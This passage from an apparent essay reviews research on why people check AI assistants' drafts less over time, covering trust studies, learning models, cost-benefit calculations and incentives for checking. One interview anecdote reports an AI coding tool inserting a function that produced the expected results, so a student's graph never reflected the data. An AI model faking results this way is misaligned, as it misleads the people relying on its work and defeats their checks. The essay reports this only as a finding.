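If people learn from results, an error they notice should change what they do next, and a recent error should matter more than an old one. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error has only a quarter of its original influence after 13 correct answers (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had labeled harmful or harmless. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. The AI made either no errors or one, in which it flagged a harmless image as dangerous. The error was serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

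Average trust was slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). People who saw a serious error at the very end gave the lowest rating, 2.72. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues conclude that late, serious errors damage trust the most. However, the comparisons they list as significant all come from the military scenario, and they compare a late serious error with minor errors or no error, not with an equally serious error at the start. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that a serious error lowers trust than that its timing matters. Some people described the recovery in trust that a learning rule predicts. One moderator first thought the AI was bad because it got the first image wrong, then changed their mind as the correct answers added up. Others were unmoved by the later successes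 and said that humans should always check a system that can make such a mistake.

The researchers asked participants only about trust, so it is unknown whether any of them would have checked more. Freel and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after it had failed catastrophically in a simulation.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people gave up fairly simple algorithms after even minor mistakes and judged the algorithms more harshly than they would a human adviser. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. In other experiments, people preferred algorithms to human judgment, so aversion is not a general rule.

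Anthis and colleagues then tested reactions to a generative AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 people watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. They guessed beforehand whether each attempt would succeed, earning 10 cents for a correct guess, and saw a summary of the failures afterwards. Then they bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The bids determined whether they could use it and what they might pay, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

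On average, people who had seen one failure bid 27 cents, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. People who had seen more failures valued the tool less. These were three separate groups, so the figures do not track how any one person's confidence changed with each failure.

People reacted less than the odds would justify. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration and cared only about average winnings, the three groups would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The first group actually bid 6 cents more than the third, instead of 20. Its low bids may reflect aversion to the tool, or participants may have doubted that they could write the instructions well, which they had to do themselves. Every participant saw at least one failure, so the experiment cannot measure how much the first failure matters.

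Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The difference was only about a cent and could have been due to chance. This matters to the analyst because AI systems sometimes get simple tasks wrong while doing difficult ones well. If she sees the assistant add two numbers incorrectly, she may be no more alarmed than if it had misread a complicated tax note.

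A strong reaction to a single error can be reasonable, even if it looks like an overreaction. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that her AI assistant is wrong on 2% of drafts, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wrong on 20% of them. Her overall estimate of the error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the first draft she checks contains an error, then by Bayes' rule the chance that she has the worse assistant rises from 10% to 53%, and her estimate of the error rate triples to about 11.5%.

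After revising her estimate, she could check every draft or stop using the assistant. If she stops using it, she checks no drafts, and a log of her checks would look the same as that of someone who had come to trust the assistant completely. Researchers who count checks therefore also need to count the drafts that people accept.

### Using AI more after using it

A few successful uses of AI may make people more willing to use it again, even when it has not helped them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) split 592 people into three groups. One group had to use a chatbot for two simple tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or adding up numbers, another had to do them alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two new easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

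People who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone used it about as much as the control group did, so the difference arose because starting with the chatbot increased later use.

On the later tasks, people who used the chatbot took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't, and said the work took slightly more effort. Someone who learned accurately from these results would use the chatbot less. But people who had started with it were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. They did each task only one way, so they never saw how long the other way would have taken.

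Two tasks give people little experience, though, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept doing what they had just been doing. The LVOC model allows for similar inertia in effort. To separate learning from inertia, researchers would need to let people take a break, or vary how good the results are while keeping the number of uses the same. If people who got bad results from the chatbot were still more willing to use it afterwards, inertia would be the better explanation.

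People can use AI more without checking it less. If an analyst goes from asking AI for five drafts a week to asking for ten, and still checks every one, both her use of AI and her checking double.

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking in their coursework. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use could change how much mental effort seems "worth it" to a student, which is close to what the LVOC model proposes. Previous experience with AI did not protect students from the effect, so there was no sign that they became more careful as they got to know its faults.

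However, the students were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show that AI use changed their habits. Students who already disliked effortful thinking may have been quicker to take up AI. The questions were also about thinking in general rather than checking AI answers. A student may put little thought into an essay and still look up every reference the chatbot supplied.

### People who say they always check

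Interviews with graduate students suggest that experience with AI doesn't usually make people careless. Many of the 36 students interviewed in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) said they were not relaxed about errors. Viana and colleagues sum up the attitude as assuming that the output is wrong until checked. All but one of the students used language models, mostly for writing, summaries and quick questions. Thirty-one said they verified the output against other sources, and 12 compared answers from different models.

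Experience had made some people more careful with AI or led them to use it less. Twenty-five described losing trust, and 22 had stopped using a language model for particular tasks while keeping it for others. One had stopped using it to find research papers because it kept inventing them. This person said that sorting out the real ones took "as much time or more" than searching without it, and was probably right.

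Another student, who used AI to write statistical code, relied on it heavily at first and gradually forgot basic steps. Then a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The student eventually found that the AI had added a function that generated the expected results, and that they had accepted this code without noticing. Over about two years, the student came to use the AI as a last resort, after documentation and search engines. Recent lab rules against using AI for data input and generating text reinforced this habit.

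These accounts conflict with the expectation that experience leads everyone to stop checking, but they are easier to reconcile with the idea that people learn from results, because the students had encountered many errors. Thirty-five of the 36 mentioned fabricated output, and 31 mentioned answers based on a misunderstanding of the question. Errors in code and references are also easier to discover than a wrong figure in a brief, since code may fail when run and anyone can search for a cited paper that doesn't exist. People who often catch errors, or are often embarrassed by them, have good reason to keep checking.

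But we should be cautious about what people say they do. In these interviews, held between May and September 2025, a graduate student may not have wanted to admit to a university researcher that they accepted AI output without checking it. "I verify the answers" could also mean every answer or one in ten. In another study by Yu and colleagues, people asked how they would do a set of simple tasks chose AI for 33% of them, while others who did the tasks used it on 47%. Because the two groups were different people, the study doesn't show that any individual misjudged their own use, but the gap suggests that people are not very good at describing their own AI habits.

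Of the 36 students, 28 named overreliance as a risk of using language models and 31 said they verified the output, so at least 23 said both. They may check because they know they are tempted not to, or they may check less than they would like to think.

### When experience should lead to more checking

The same learning rule can produce a decline in checking, a sudden return to it, or a steady habit, depending on how often people notice errors. Suppose the analyst in the running example has stopped checking and expects to lose nothing by accepting drafts. Then an error surfaces and she loses 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, her expected loss from accepting rises to 10 per draft. That is far more than the effort of a check, which is 1, so she starts checking again.

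Each time she checks a draft and finds it correct, she learns that accepting it would have been harmless. The harm she expects from accepting a draft falls by a tenth each time. After 22 correct drafts in a row it is below 1, and she stops checking after about a month.

If she notices 30% of the errors that slip through, she will then accept about 167 drafts on average before she notices another. Allowing for the errors she catches during her careful periods, she will check about one draft in seven over the long run. If the assistant is instead wrong on 10% of drafts and she notices 80% of the errors that slip through, she will rarely go a month without finding an error, so she will check more than four drafts in five. The first pattern resembles the predicted decline, and the second resembles what most of the graduate students described.

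These figures assume that one bad experience has a moderate effect that soon fades. A person who gives the latest result more weight will react more sharply and calm down sooner. The simple rule does not cover people who never forget one humiliating mistake.

The example also shows how an average can hide changes in individual behavior. Suppose an office has 50 such analysts, each at a different point between one noticed error and the next. About seven of them will be checking on any given day, both now and six months later. A researcher who arrived after the first few months would see no decline in checking, even though every analyst repeatedly drifts back to accepting. The researcher would see the drift only by lining up the analysts' records from the day each last noticed an error. In the first few weeks with a new assistant, however, most analysts would be losing interest in checking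 at about the same time, so the office average would fall.

If stated trust depends on the same experiences, it should follow a similar course, rising while nothing goes wrong and dropping after a noticed error. But it may not match checking closely. An analyst could sincerely say she trusts the assistant and still check any draft going to a court. She could also distrust it but accept its drafts because she has no time to check them.

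### Counting checks over time

Testing the predicted decline requires recording the same people's checks from their first weeks with an assistant onwards, and none of the studies of AI users above did this. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest by logging searches and clicks as people made them, but they mainly compared different displays, and right answers with wrong ones. Since people answered the eight questions in random order, the same logs could be used to test whether they searched less on the last question than on the first. But their behaviour in a session of about 24 minutes, with half the answers wrong, would be a poor guide to how people behave over a year of mostly correct drafts.

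Viana and colleagues describe changes over a much longer period, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to say. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh followed people across repeated sessions, but they counted the failures people caught, and their automation was a monitor in a simulated cockpit. The remaining results fit only parts of the learning account. Shaw and Nave measured how often people followed wrong advice, Freel and colleagues asked about trust, Anthis and colleagues asked for bids, Yu and colleagues recorded whether people used AI at all, and Choudhuri and colleagues asked students about their thinking habits. Changing trust, with no learning about the value of effort, could explain most of these findings equally well.

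Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a programmer, are a promising source of better evidence. Many of them ask for permission before they act, so their logs can show whether a user approves each action or lets the agent continue without asking, and these logs can cover months of real work. But a programmer who stops approving each step may still read the finished code, test it or interrupt when something looks wrong. To measure checking, the logs would also have to include those activities and the time spent on them, since someone can click "approve" without reading anything.

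The most useful logs would also record when each user discovered an error. If people review the agent's work more closely for a few weeks after finding an error and then gradually stop, they are probably learning from results. If their reviewing declines at the same rate whether or not they have recently found an error, fatigue, habit or a growing workload would be a better explanation.

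## Other explanations for a decline in checking

If logs showed an analyst checking fewer of an AI assistant's drafts each month, they would not show why. She might have learned from unrewarding checks that checking isn't worth the effort. She might also have judged correctly that the assistant is good enough, or come to trust it more than it deserves, or she might be tired by the time the drafts arrive.

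### When stopping is right

Lijo works out how long a sensible person would check a draft, using the theory of search from Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing the error takes R minutes. If the checker misses it, she or someone else will spend c minutes dealing with it later.

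In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to sort out. Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong. At first, each minute the analyst spends checking saves an average of 0.02 × (600 − 10) ÷ 5 = 2.36 minutes of later work. Further minutes save less, because she would probably have found any error by then. After 4.3 minutes, further checking takes more time than it saves.

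Checking is worthwhile at all only if that first minute saves more than a minute, which means the error rate must be above κ/(c − R). In the example, this is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The formula also gives the best checking time for any error rate:

| Error rate of the assistant | Best checking time per draft | Drafts that still go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
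| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

If the error rate of the analyst's assistant fell from 10% to 2%, she should cut her checking time by about two-thirds, so a steep decline in her logs would be justified. Her finished work would be no more accurate than before, because she would have used the whole improvement to save time.

These figures assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that errors don't become easier or harder to find as she keeps looking. Lijo reports that the formula for checking time fails without the second assumption. Even then, someone who overrates the assistant will still check for no longer than she should, and usually for less time.

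The analyst also has to find out the error rate. If an assistant were wrong on 0.85% of drafts, the chance of having seen no errors would fall below 5% only at the 352nd draft. Lijo therefore says that establishing with 95% confidence that the assistant is good enough to leave unchecked takes 352 thorough audits that find no errors. At one draft every working day, or about 250 a year, that is about 17 months.

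In the running example, the break-even error rate is 1.25% and a check misses one error in five, so the analyst would need 299 clean checks to be 95% confident that the assistant's error rate is below break-even. The reinforcement learner who gave up after seven had ruled out only error rates above about 44%. But 95% confidence is a demanding standard. An assistant that is wrong on 1% of drafts is good enough to leave unchecked here, yet there is only a 9% chance that 299 checks would find no errors. Someone who stops sooner may therefore be making a reasonable bet.

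How much evidence a worker should want depends on which mistake would be worse. Lijo calculates the loss from believing that an assistant is ten times better or ten times worse than it is. Overtrust wastes 6.7κ per draft, or 33.5 minutes in the example, while undertrust wastes 1.4κ, or 7 minutes. Timing the work doesn't reveal that overtrust is worse, because the overtrusting worker appears to save about 12 minutes on each draft.

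Lijo concludes that people should err on the side of distrust. But the figure for overtrust applies only when the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold, or above 8.5% here. At an error rate of 2%, Lijo's formulas give a loss of only 2.5 minutes per draft from overtrust, while the loss from undertrust is still 7 minutes. The advice is therefore sound for a poor assistant, but in this example it is wrong for any assistant with an error rate below about 3%.

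A decline in checking is a mistake if the assistant's error rate on that kind of work is still above the break-even rate, counting losses that fall on other people. The decline is justified if the assistant has improved enough, errors have become less serious, or the analyst used to check too much. Researchers cannot tell whether it is a mistake from logs of checking alone. They also need an independent audit of the drafts and a rough estimate of the loss a missed error causes.

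### Changing one's mind about the assistant

Even a mistaken decline need not come from learning what effort is worth. The analyst may have kept the same view of effort and changed her view of the assistant. Trattner describes how such a belief might change with an equation for perceived reliability:

perceived reliability = (W × stated reliability + drafts that proved right) ÷ (W + drafts seen)

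W is the weight, measured in drafts, that a person gives to what she heard about the assistant beforehand. If W is 10, the figure she was told counts as much as her own experience with ten drafts.

Suppose the analyst hears that the assistant is right 98% of the time, gives this a weight of 10 and then sees seven correct drafts. Her perceived reliability rises to (9.8 + 7) ÷ 17 = 98.8%. She now thinks 1.2% of drafts are wrong, just below the break-even rate of 1.25%, so she stops checking. The reinforcement learner with a learning rate of 0.1 also came to prefer not checking after seven correct drafts. The exact match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but a researcher with only these logs could not tell the two people apart.

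The analyst and the reinforcement learner would differ more after an error. If the eighth draft is wrong, the analyst's estimate of the error rate rises to 6.7%, and she needs another 79 correct drafts before it falls below 1.25% again. The reinforcement learner stopped checking 24 checks after catching an early error. Other values of W and the learning rate would change both numbers, so a researcher would have to estimate both parameters first.

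Trattner's equation assumes that people learn of every error, because the theory concerns training in which an independent explanation follows each answer. With that feedback, the analyst's estimate would eventually settle at the true error rate of 2%, and she would go back to checking. In an office where people discover one error in ten and count the other drafts as correct, her estimate would settle at 0.2%. Trattner explicitly excludes everyday use with unnoticed errors from the theory.

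The theory also describes what people remember from checking, not how they learn its value. In the model, people check more when they doubt the assistant or feel confident in their own judgment, and less when checking takes more effort. Someone who caught ten errors that didn't matter would keep checking, because only the number of errors affects her belief, whereas someone learning the value of a check would lose interest.

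Trattner has so far tested the model only in simulations. When simulated people could copy the assistant's answer, they checked 57% of claims if the assistant made errors, 40% if they had only heard that it did, and 16% if they had heard that it was always right. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real people.

Lijo tested whether a belief alone can stop a checker from checking, but the checker was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its instructions gave the cost of looking up a figure and the cost of missing an error. When given an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when its instructions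 gave the true rate.

Each review was a separate session, so the model had no past checks to learn from, and a false belief was enough to reduce its checking. But people seldom work with prices written into their instructions, and Lijo says the experiment shows nothing directly about people.

### What people believe and what they choose

If beliefs about the assistant explained the whole decline, people who stopped checking would also say that errors were very unlikely. In experiments on rare events, people's choices often don't match their stated beliefs.

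In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009), 24 students chose 100 times between two buttons. One always took away 3 points. The other took away 20 points on 15% of trials and nothing otherwise, so the average loss was the same. In the second half of the trials, students also estimated the chance that the risky button would take away 20 points on the next trial.

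The students' estimates of the chance of the loss averaged 27%, although they had seen it on only about 16% of trials. If 27% were correct, the risky button would lose an average of 5.4 points per press, nearly twice as much as the safe one. Yet they chose the risky button 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the chance of the loss and mostly chose the risky button, so the pattern did not come from cautious students giving high estimates while reckless ones made the risky choices.

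In another experiment, the rare event was a gain, which is closer to catching an error. Twenty students could take 2.7 points for certain or a 15% chance of 18 points. They estimated the chance at 21%, which would make the gamble worth about 3.8 points, but they chose the gamble only 23% of the time. Similarly, an analyst might say that 5% of drafts are wrong, which would make a check worth 3 in the running example, and still not check them.

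Students' beliefs and choices moved in opposite directions after a loss. They put the chance of another loss at 18% right after one, compared with 28% at other times, perhaps because they felt their bad luck was over. But they also became more cautious, choosing the risky button 56% of the time after a loss and 77% otherwise, over all 100 trials.

Barron and Yechiam found something similar when they asked 85 Israeli students about a recent period of suicide bombings. Students reported being more careful than usual on the day after a fatal attack, but they rated another attack as less likely than after a quiet day. Different students answered the two questions, and all of them relied on memory, so this evidence is weaker.

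Barron and Yechiam suggest that rare events come to mind easily when people estimate how common they are, but that people base their choices on small samples, as in the naïve sampler model. In *Noisy retrieval models of over- and undersensitivity to rare events*, Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) agree about the small samples but think people overestimate rare events because they confuse the current task with others they have met.

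However, in a second experiment with 40 students, those who thought the loss was more likely chose the risky button less often (a correlation of −0.48). What people think of an assistant probably has some influence on how much they check it. But a researcher can't assume that someone who stopped checking no longer expects errors, or that someone who expects errors is checking for them.

### Hearing about errors and meeting them

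If beliefs do affect checking, telling people about errors might be enough to keep them checking. The fifth premise would then be false, because something other than experience would be sustaining the checking. The evidence suggests that whether telling people works depends on when they hear about the errors and how specific the information is.

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, had people choose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some people read about this risk before they started, while others read about it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been present from the start.

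In their second experiment, the screen also showed what the other button would have paid. By the halfway point, both groups had the same information, but in a different order. Over the last 50 choices, people with the early warning took the risk 53% of the time, compared with 80% for people with the late warning. The researchers excluded the few people who had encountered the $15 loss. In a third experiment, they held back any losses until the end so that they could include everyone in the analysis, and found a similar difference (46% compared with 71%).

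Whether the warning came before or after the experience would make no difference to someone who combined the evidence by Bayes' rule, or in Trattner's equation, which adds up what a person has heard and what she has seen. Barron and colleagues attribute between 10% and 30% of the difference that order made to inertia, people's tendency to repeat their previous choices. They attribute the rest to the late warning having less influence on people who already had their own safe experience.

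Ignoring the late warning was not necessarily a mistake, because the risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average. The experiment shows only that a warning is less effective after a run of good results. An analyst who first hears about the 2% error rate after 50 uneventful drafts may therefore take less notice of it than a colleague who hears it on her first day.

Barron and colleagues also describe what happened after the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a strong warning on cisapride, a stomach drug, in 1995. Use fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among patients who had taken it before. These patients were not randomly assigned to groups, and those who came back to the drug may have been the ones it suited.

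Experiencing an aid's error can prompt people to check more than a warning does. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid alerted them to faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training.

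In the test that followed, the students who had experienced the aid's failures in training looked up information about 19 times a minute while the aid reported no problem, compared with 14 times for students who had only heard the warning. When the aid then missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to react in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When it missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. A single missed fault had apparently helped the warned students about as much as the training had helped the others.

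But students who had experienced missed alarms were no more careful about the aid's recommended repairs. At the end, 74% of all the students followed a wrong recommendation. Most of these students had not looked up everything they needed to test it, but a fifth had and still followed it. An analyst who catches a wrong revenue figure may likewise start checking revenue but keep trusting the margins.

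Learned value explains this fairly well, because a missed alarm shows people that checking is worthwhile and a general warning does not. But the belief account can explain it too. The warning did not include how often the aid failed, so students may have given it very little weight. Trattner makes the same point about the notice that an AI assistant can make mistakes. If people treat the notice like a stated error rate and give it little weight, its effect will be small and will fade as they see correct answers.

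*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also warns that people who see the same disclaimer repeatedly may stop noticing it, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more. A specific accuracy figure may work better. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people relied less on an AI when they knew how accurate it was, and so avoided losses from following poor advice. But overall, their final judgments were about as accurate without this information (37%) as with it (38%). The experiment measured reliance on the AI, so it doesn't show whether knowing the AI's accuracy makes people check its advice.

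### Fatigue, habit and polish

Checking can also decline without people learning anything about the assistant or the value of checking. Fatigue, for example, makes each check take more effort. If the effort in the running example doubles from 1 to 2 by late afternoon, a check goes from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 0.4, and the analyst is right to skip it. Her logs should then show less checking at the end of each day and a recovery the next morning, rather than a decline over months.

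Failing vigilance means she still looks but notices less. This is more likely when errors are rare, because people often miss rare items in visual searches. If her chance of finding an error dropped from 80% to 40%, each check would lose 0.2 on average. She might spend as long on each draft as before, in which case her logs would show no decline even though more errors got through.

An analyst can also check less because other work takes her attention, as seemed to happen in the flight simulation of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that this happens to experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not prevent it. If her workload grows every month, she could therefore check less every month, whatever her checks have found.

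Fatigue and failing vigilance can take a long time to set in. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, neither group looked up significantly less information over the first nine faults of the test, which the aid handled correctly. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a small decline, but its results give no sign that people quickly stop checking in a session of this kind.

Habit is harder to distinguish from learned value. An analyst who has accepted 50 drafts in a row may accept the next one out of routine. She may once have had good reason to accept them, but the habit can continue after that reason is gone. If accepting drafts suddenly began to have bad consequences, a person acting on its learned value would soon change, while a person acting out of habit would take longer. But someone with a low learning rate would also change slowly, so speed alone is not enough to identify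 habit.

Polished presentation can explain why people check too little from the start, since a confident, tidy draft gives them little reason to doubt it. It can explain a decline only if the drafts become more polished over time, as they might when the assistant is updated. Alternatively, the analyst may gradually learn to treat good writing as a sign of accuracy, but then she checks less because her belief about the assistant has changed.

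### What would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an analyst has largely stopped checking. The table shows what each explanation, in its simplest form, predicts she would do after each of five events. In the first row, she is right that checking isn't worth the effort. In the second, she thinks the assistant is better than it is.

| Why she stopped | Learns the true error rate | Sees the errors she missed | Gets paid for each check | Gets a rest | Meets one costly error |
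|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking isn't worth the effort | No change | Little change | Checks until the pay stops | No change | Little change |
| She overrates the assistant | Checks more at once | Checks more as the number of errors grows | Checks until the pay stops | No change | Checks more, whatever the size of the loss |
| She has learned that checks don't pay | Little change at first | Checks more, especially if the losses were large | Continues for a while after the pay stops | No change | Checks much more, then gradually less |
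| Fatigue or failing vigilance | Little change | Recovers briefly | Recovers partly | Recovers, then declines again | Recovers briefly |
| Habit | Little change | Changes slowly | Continues after the pay stops if checking has become a new habit | Little change | May break the habit for a while |
| Polished drafts | Still checks mainly the untidy ones | Checks more if the wrong drafts looked tidy | Checks until the pay stops | No change | Checks drafts that look like the bad one |

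No single column separates all the explanations. Under most of them, people check more after seeing errors they missed, so showing them those errors would be a poor test, though it might be useful in an office. The effect of paying people to check is also hard to interpret. An analyst who is paid to check will see many correct drafts, which may improve her opinion of the assistant so much that, once the pay stops, she checks even less than she did before.

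Varying the size of the loss would be a better test because it changes the value of checking without changing how reliable the assistant appears to be. In Trattner's equation, an error counts the same whether it costs ten cents or ten dollars, but someone who learns the value of checking should react more to the ten-dollar error.

Suppose participants work through 200 short AI summaries, ten of which contain an error, with the source one click away. A computer randomly selects half for them to check, and they must accept the rest. It then shows whether each summary was right. Everyone gets the same summaries and instructions, so everyone sees the same errors and makes the same number of checks. But each missed error costs participants in one group 20 cents and those in the other $2.

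Participants then get another 100 summaries and decide for themselves which to check. They can leave when they finish, so each check uses their own time. They know that a missed error now costs $1. Half of each group is accurately told that the assistant is wrong on 2% of the new summaries, and the other half that it is wrong on 10%. Participants estimate the error rate as they work but see no results until the end.

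If checking depends only on beliefs about the assistant, people told that its error rate is 10% should check more than people told it is 2%, and their earlier losses should make no difference. If people learned what checking was worth, those who had faced the $2 losses should check more, even though everyone now faces the same losses. Habit could not explain that difference, because both groups practised checking equally often. However, expensive errors may be more memorable and make the assistant seem less reliable, which is why participants also estimate its error rate. If the group that had faced the $2 losses also gave higher estimates, belief could still explain the difference.

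The researchers could test two other explanations, fatigue and the appearance of the summaries, at the same time. They could give a random half of participants a break before the second part, and make half the summaries look tidier regardless of whether they were correct. If checking recovered after the break, fatigue would be a likely cause of the decline. If people mostly checked the untidy summaries, appearance would be influencing what they checked.

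This design has a weakness, because people may learn less from checks that a computer orders them to make. Sidarus and colleagues found that participants learned more slowly after choices they had not made themselves, so 200 summaries may be too few to produce much difference in learned value. Supporting the belief account would also require a large sample, because showing that two groups check equally takes far more people than showing that they differ. Trattner estimates that a comparable claim in a training experiment would require about 530 people in each condition to rule out a difference of more than two percentage points.

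## Changing the feedback so that checking visibly pays

According to the learning account, people check less over time because of their experience, which suggests that employers should change that experience. Most checks find no errors, but a small reward for checking could still make it feel worthwhile. Employers could also show people the errors they missed, or let new analysts see the assistant fail before they get used to accepting its drafts.

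### A bonus or a cheaper check

The obvious remedy is to make checking easier, for example by putting every filing one click away. Roth and colleagues compared this approach with a small bonus in the last of their four studies with a Check button. The 40 participants could take a gamble that won 10 points one time in ten and lost 1 point otherwise, choose a safe option worth 0 points, or check. Checking gave them the result of whichever option turned out better, minus 0.2 points on three trials in four and 1.4 points on the rest.

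Everyone first made 100 choices on these terms, then did two more rounds of 100. One round cut the cost of checking to a fifth, and the other kept the original cost but added a bonus of 0.4 points for each check. Half the participants did the reduced-cost round first, and half did the bonus round first. The original cost averaged 0.5 points and the reduced cost 0.1, so each change raised the average payoff from a check by 0.4 points.

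| | Original terms | Cost cut to a fifth | Bonus of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff from checking | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trials on which checking paid best | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Predicted checking rate | 32% | 37% | 58% |
| Observed checking rate | 17.7% | 27.3% | 60% |

People checked more than twice as often with the bonus as with the lower cost, a difference that a cost-benefit account doesn't predict. Someone who went by average payoffs would have checked every time in all three rounds, because gambling without a check earned only 0.1 points on average. People who only leaned towards the better option would still have checked equally often with the bonus and the lower cost.

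The learning account explains this by how often checking came out ahead. On the original terms it never did, because gambling without checking did slightly better whenever the gamble won, and playing safe did slightly better whenever it lost. Cutting the cost narrowed the gap but left checking behind on every trial, while the bonus exceeded the cost on three trials in four. The predictions in the table come from a version of the naïve sampler that first chooses between gambling and playing safe, then compares that choice with checking. The model overestimated how much people checked on the original terms but predicted the large effect of the bonus.

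A dislike of losses may also have contributed. With the lower charge for checking, people who checked lost a fraction of a point on nine trials in ten, whereas with the bonus they lost points on fewer than one in four. But this can't fully explain why people give up on checking. In the earlier study of hidden charges, a check usually won one point, one fewer than continuing, and people still gave up on it.

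The original terms always came first, so the bonus was offered to people who had largely stopped checking. On the first trial 73% checked, but at the start of the two later rounds only 46% and 38% did, although the researchers had told them the problem was new. Even with the bonus, people skipped the check on 40% of trials. After every trial they also saw what a check would have paid, so those who had stopped could discover the bonus without checking, whereas an analyst who has stopped checking would need someone to tell them about it.

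A bonus for checking works better than an equal cut in effort if the effort varies from draft to draft. If each of the analyst's checks takes effort worth exactly 1, paying her 0.8 has the same effect as cutting the effort by 0.8, and either way she ends up 0.2 behind on every draft she checks that has no error. But suppose three drafts in four take 0.4 to check and the fourth takes 2.8, which still averages 1. A bonus of 0.8 then leaves her ahead on the three quick ones, even if they have no errors. If she also learned what she had missed on unchecked drafts, the naïve sampler would predict a checking rate of about 47% with this bonus, compared with about 8% if the employer cut the effort to a fifth instead.

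When each check costs 1, the employer has to pay a bonus of slightly more than 1 per check to make checking better than not checking on most drafts. At 1.2 per check, a thousand checks cost 1,200 in bonuses and prevent 1,600 in losses, so an employer who bears the losses gains 400. Reducing the cost of each check may do little to persuade people to check, but it lowers the break-even error rate from 1.25% to 0.25%, which makes checking worthwhile even with an assistant that makes far fewer errors.

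### Paying for checks that people don't really make

In Roth and colleagues' study, a check was a single click that always gave the right answer. An analyst, however, might open the filing, scroll to the end without reading it and claim the bonus. If this reduces her chance of finding an error from 80% to 10%, each check prevents only 0.2 in losses on average, and the employer pays 1.2 for it.

If the employer paid only for errors she caught, she would earn something on just 1.6% of drafts, and most checks would again look wasted. It may be better to offer a benefit that she can get only by checking. For example, a tool could write the footnotes for a brief as she matches each figure to its page in the filing, which would save her a little typing every day whether or not the draft contained an error.

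The best evidence for a small daily benefit comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 312 participants played a repeated game in groups. In the basic version, people clearly preferred reckless behaviour, which was dangerous but better most of the time, to responsible behaviour. Another version added an option that represented using a health app, which often saved time but could occasionally lead to a large loss. The app was a worse bet than behaving responsibly, because the responsible option offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. Most participants still chose the app, even though they had a full description of the payoffs.

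Plonsky and colleagues also describe a contact-tracing app used in nursing homes. The share of employees who used it more than tripled when using it also began to save them a little time each day, and use stayed high for at least four weeks. This is encouraging because it happened at work and lasted longer than a laboratory session. But opening an app takes almost no thought, so the result doesn't show whether people would do a demanding task carefully for a small benefit.

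A reward can also keep people checking when they should stop. If the assistant improves until only 0.5% of its drafts are wrong, a check loses 0.6 on average, but an analyst who receives a bonus will probably keep checking. Two of Roth and colleagues' earlier studies give this some support, since participants kept making checks that usually gained points but lost points on average. The researchers suggest that doctors may order unnecessary tests for a similar reason. A scan for a headache usually reassures the patient, which rewards the doctor for ordering it. An employer who pays for checks therefore needs to know the assistant's error rate and review the payment when that rate changes.

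### Planting errors

An employer can also make checks succeed more often by deliberately putting errors into the drafts. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then notifies the screener about them.

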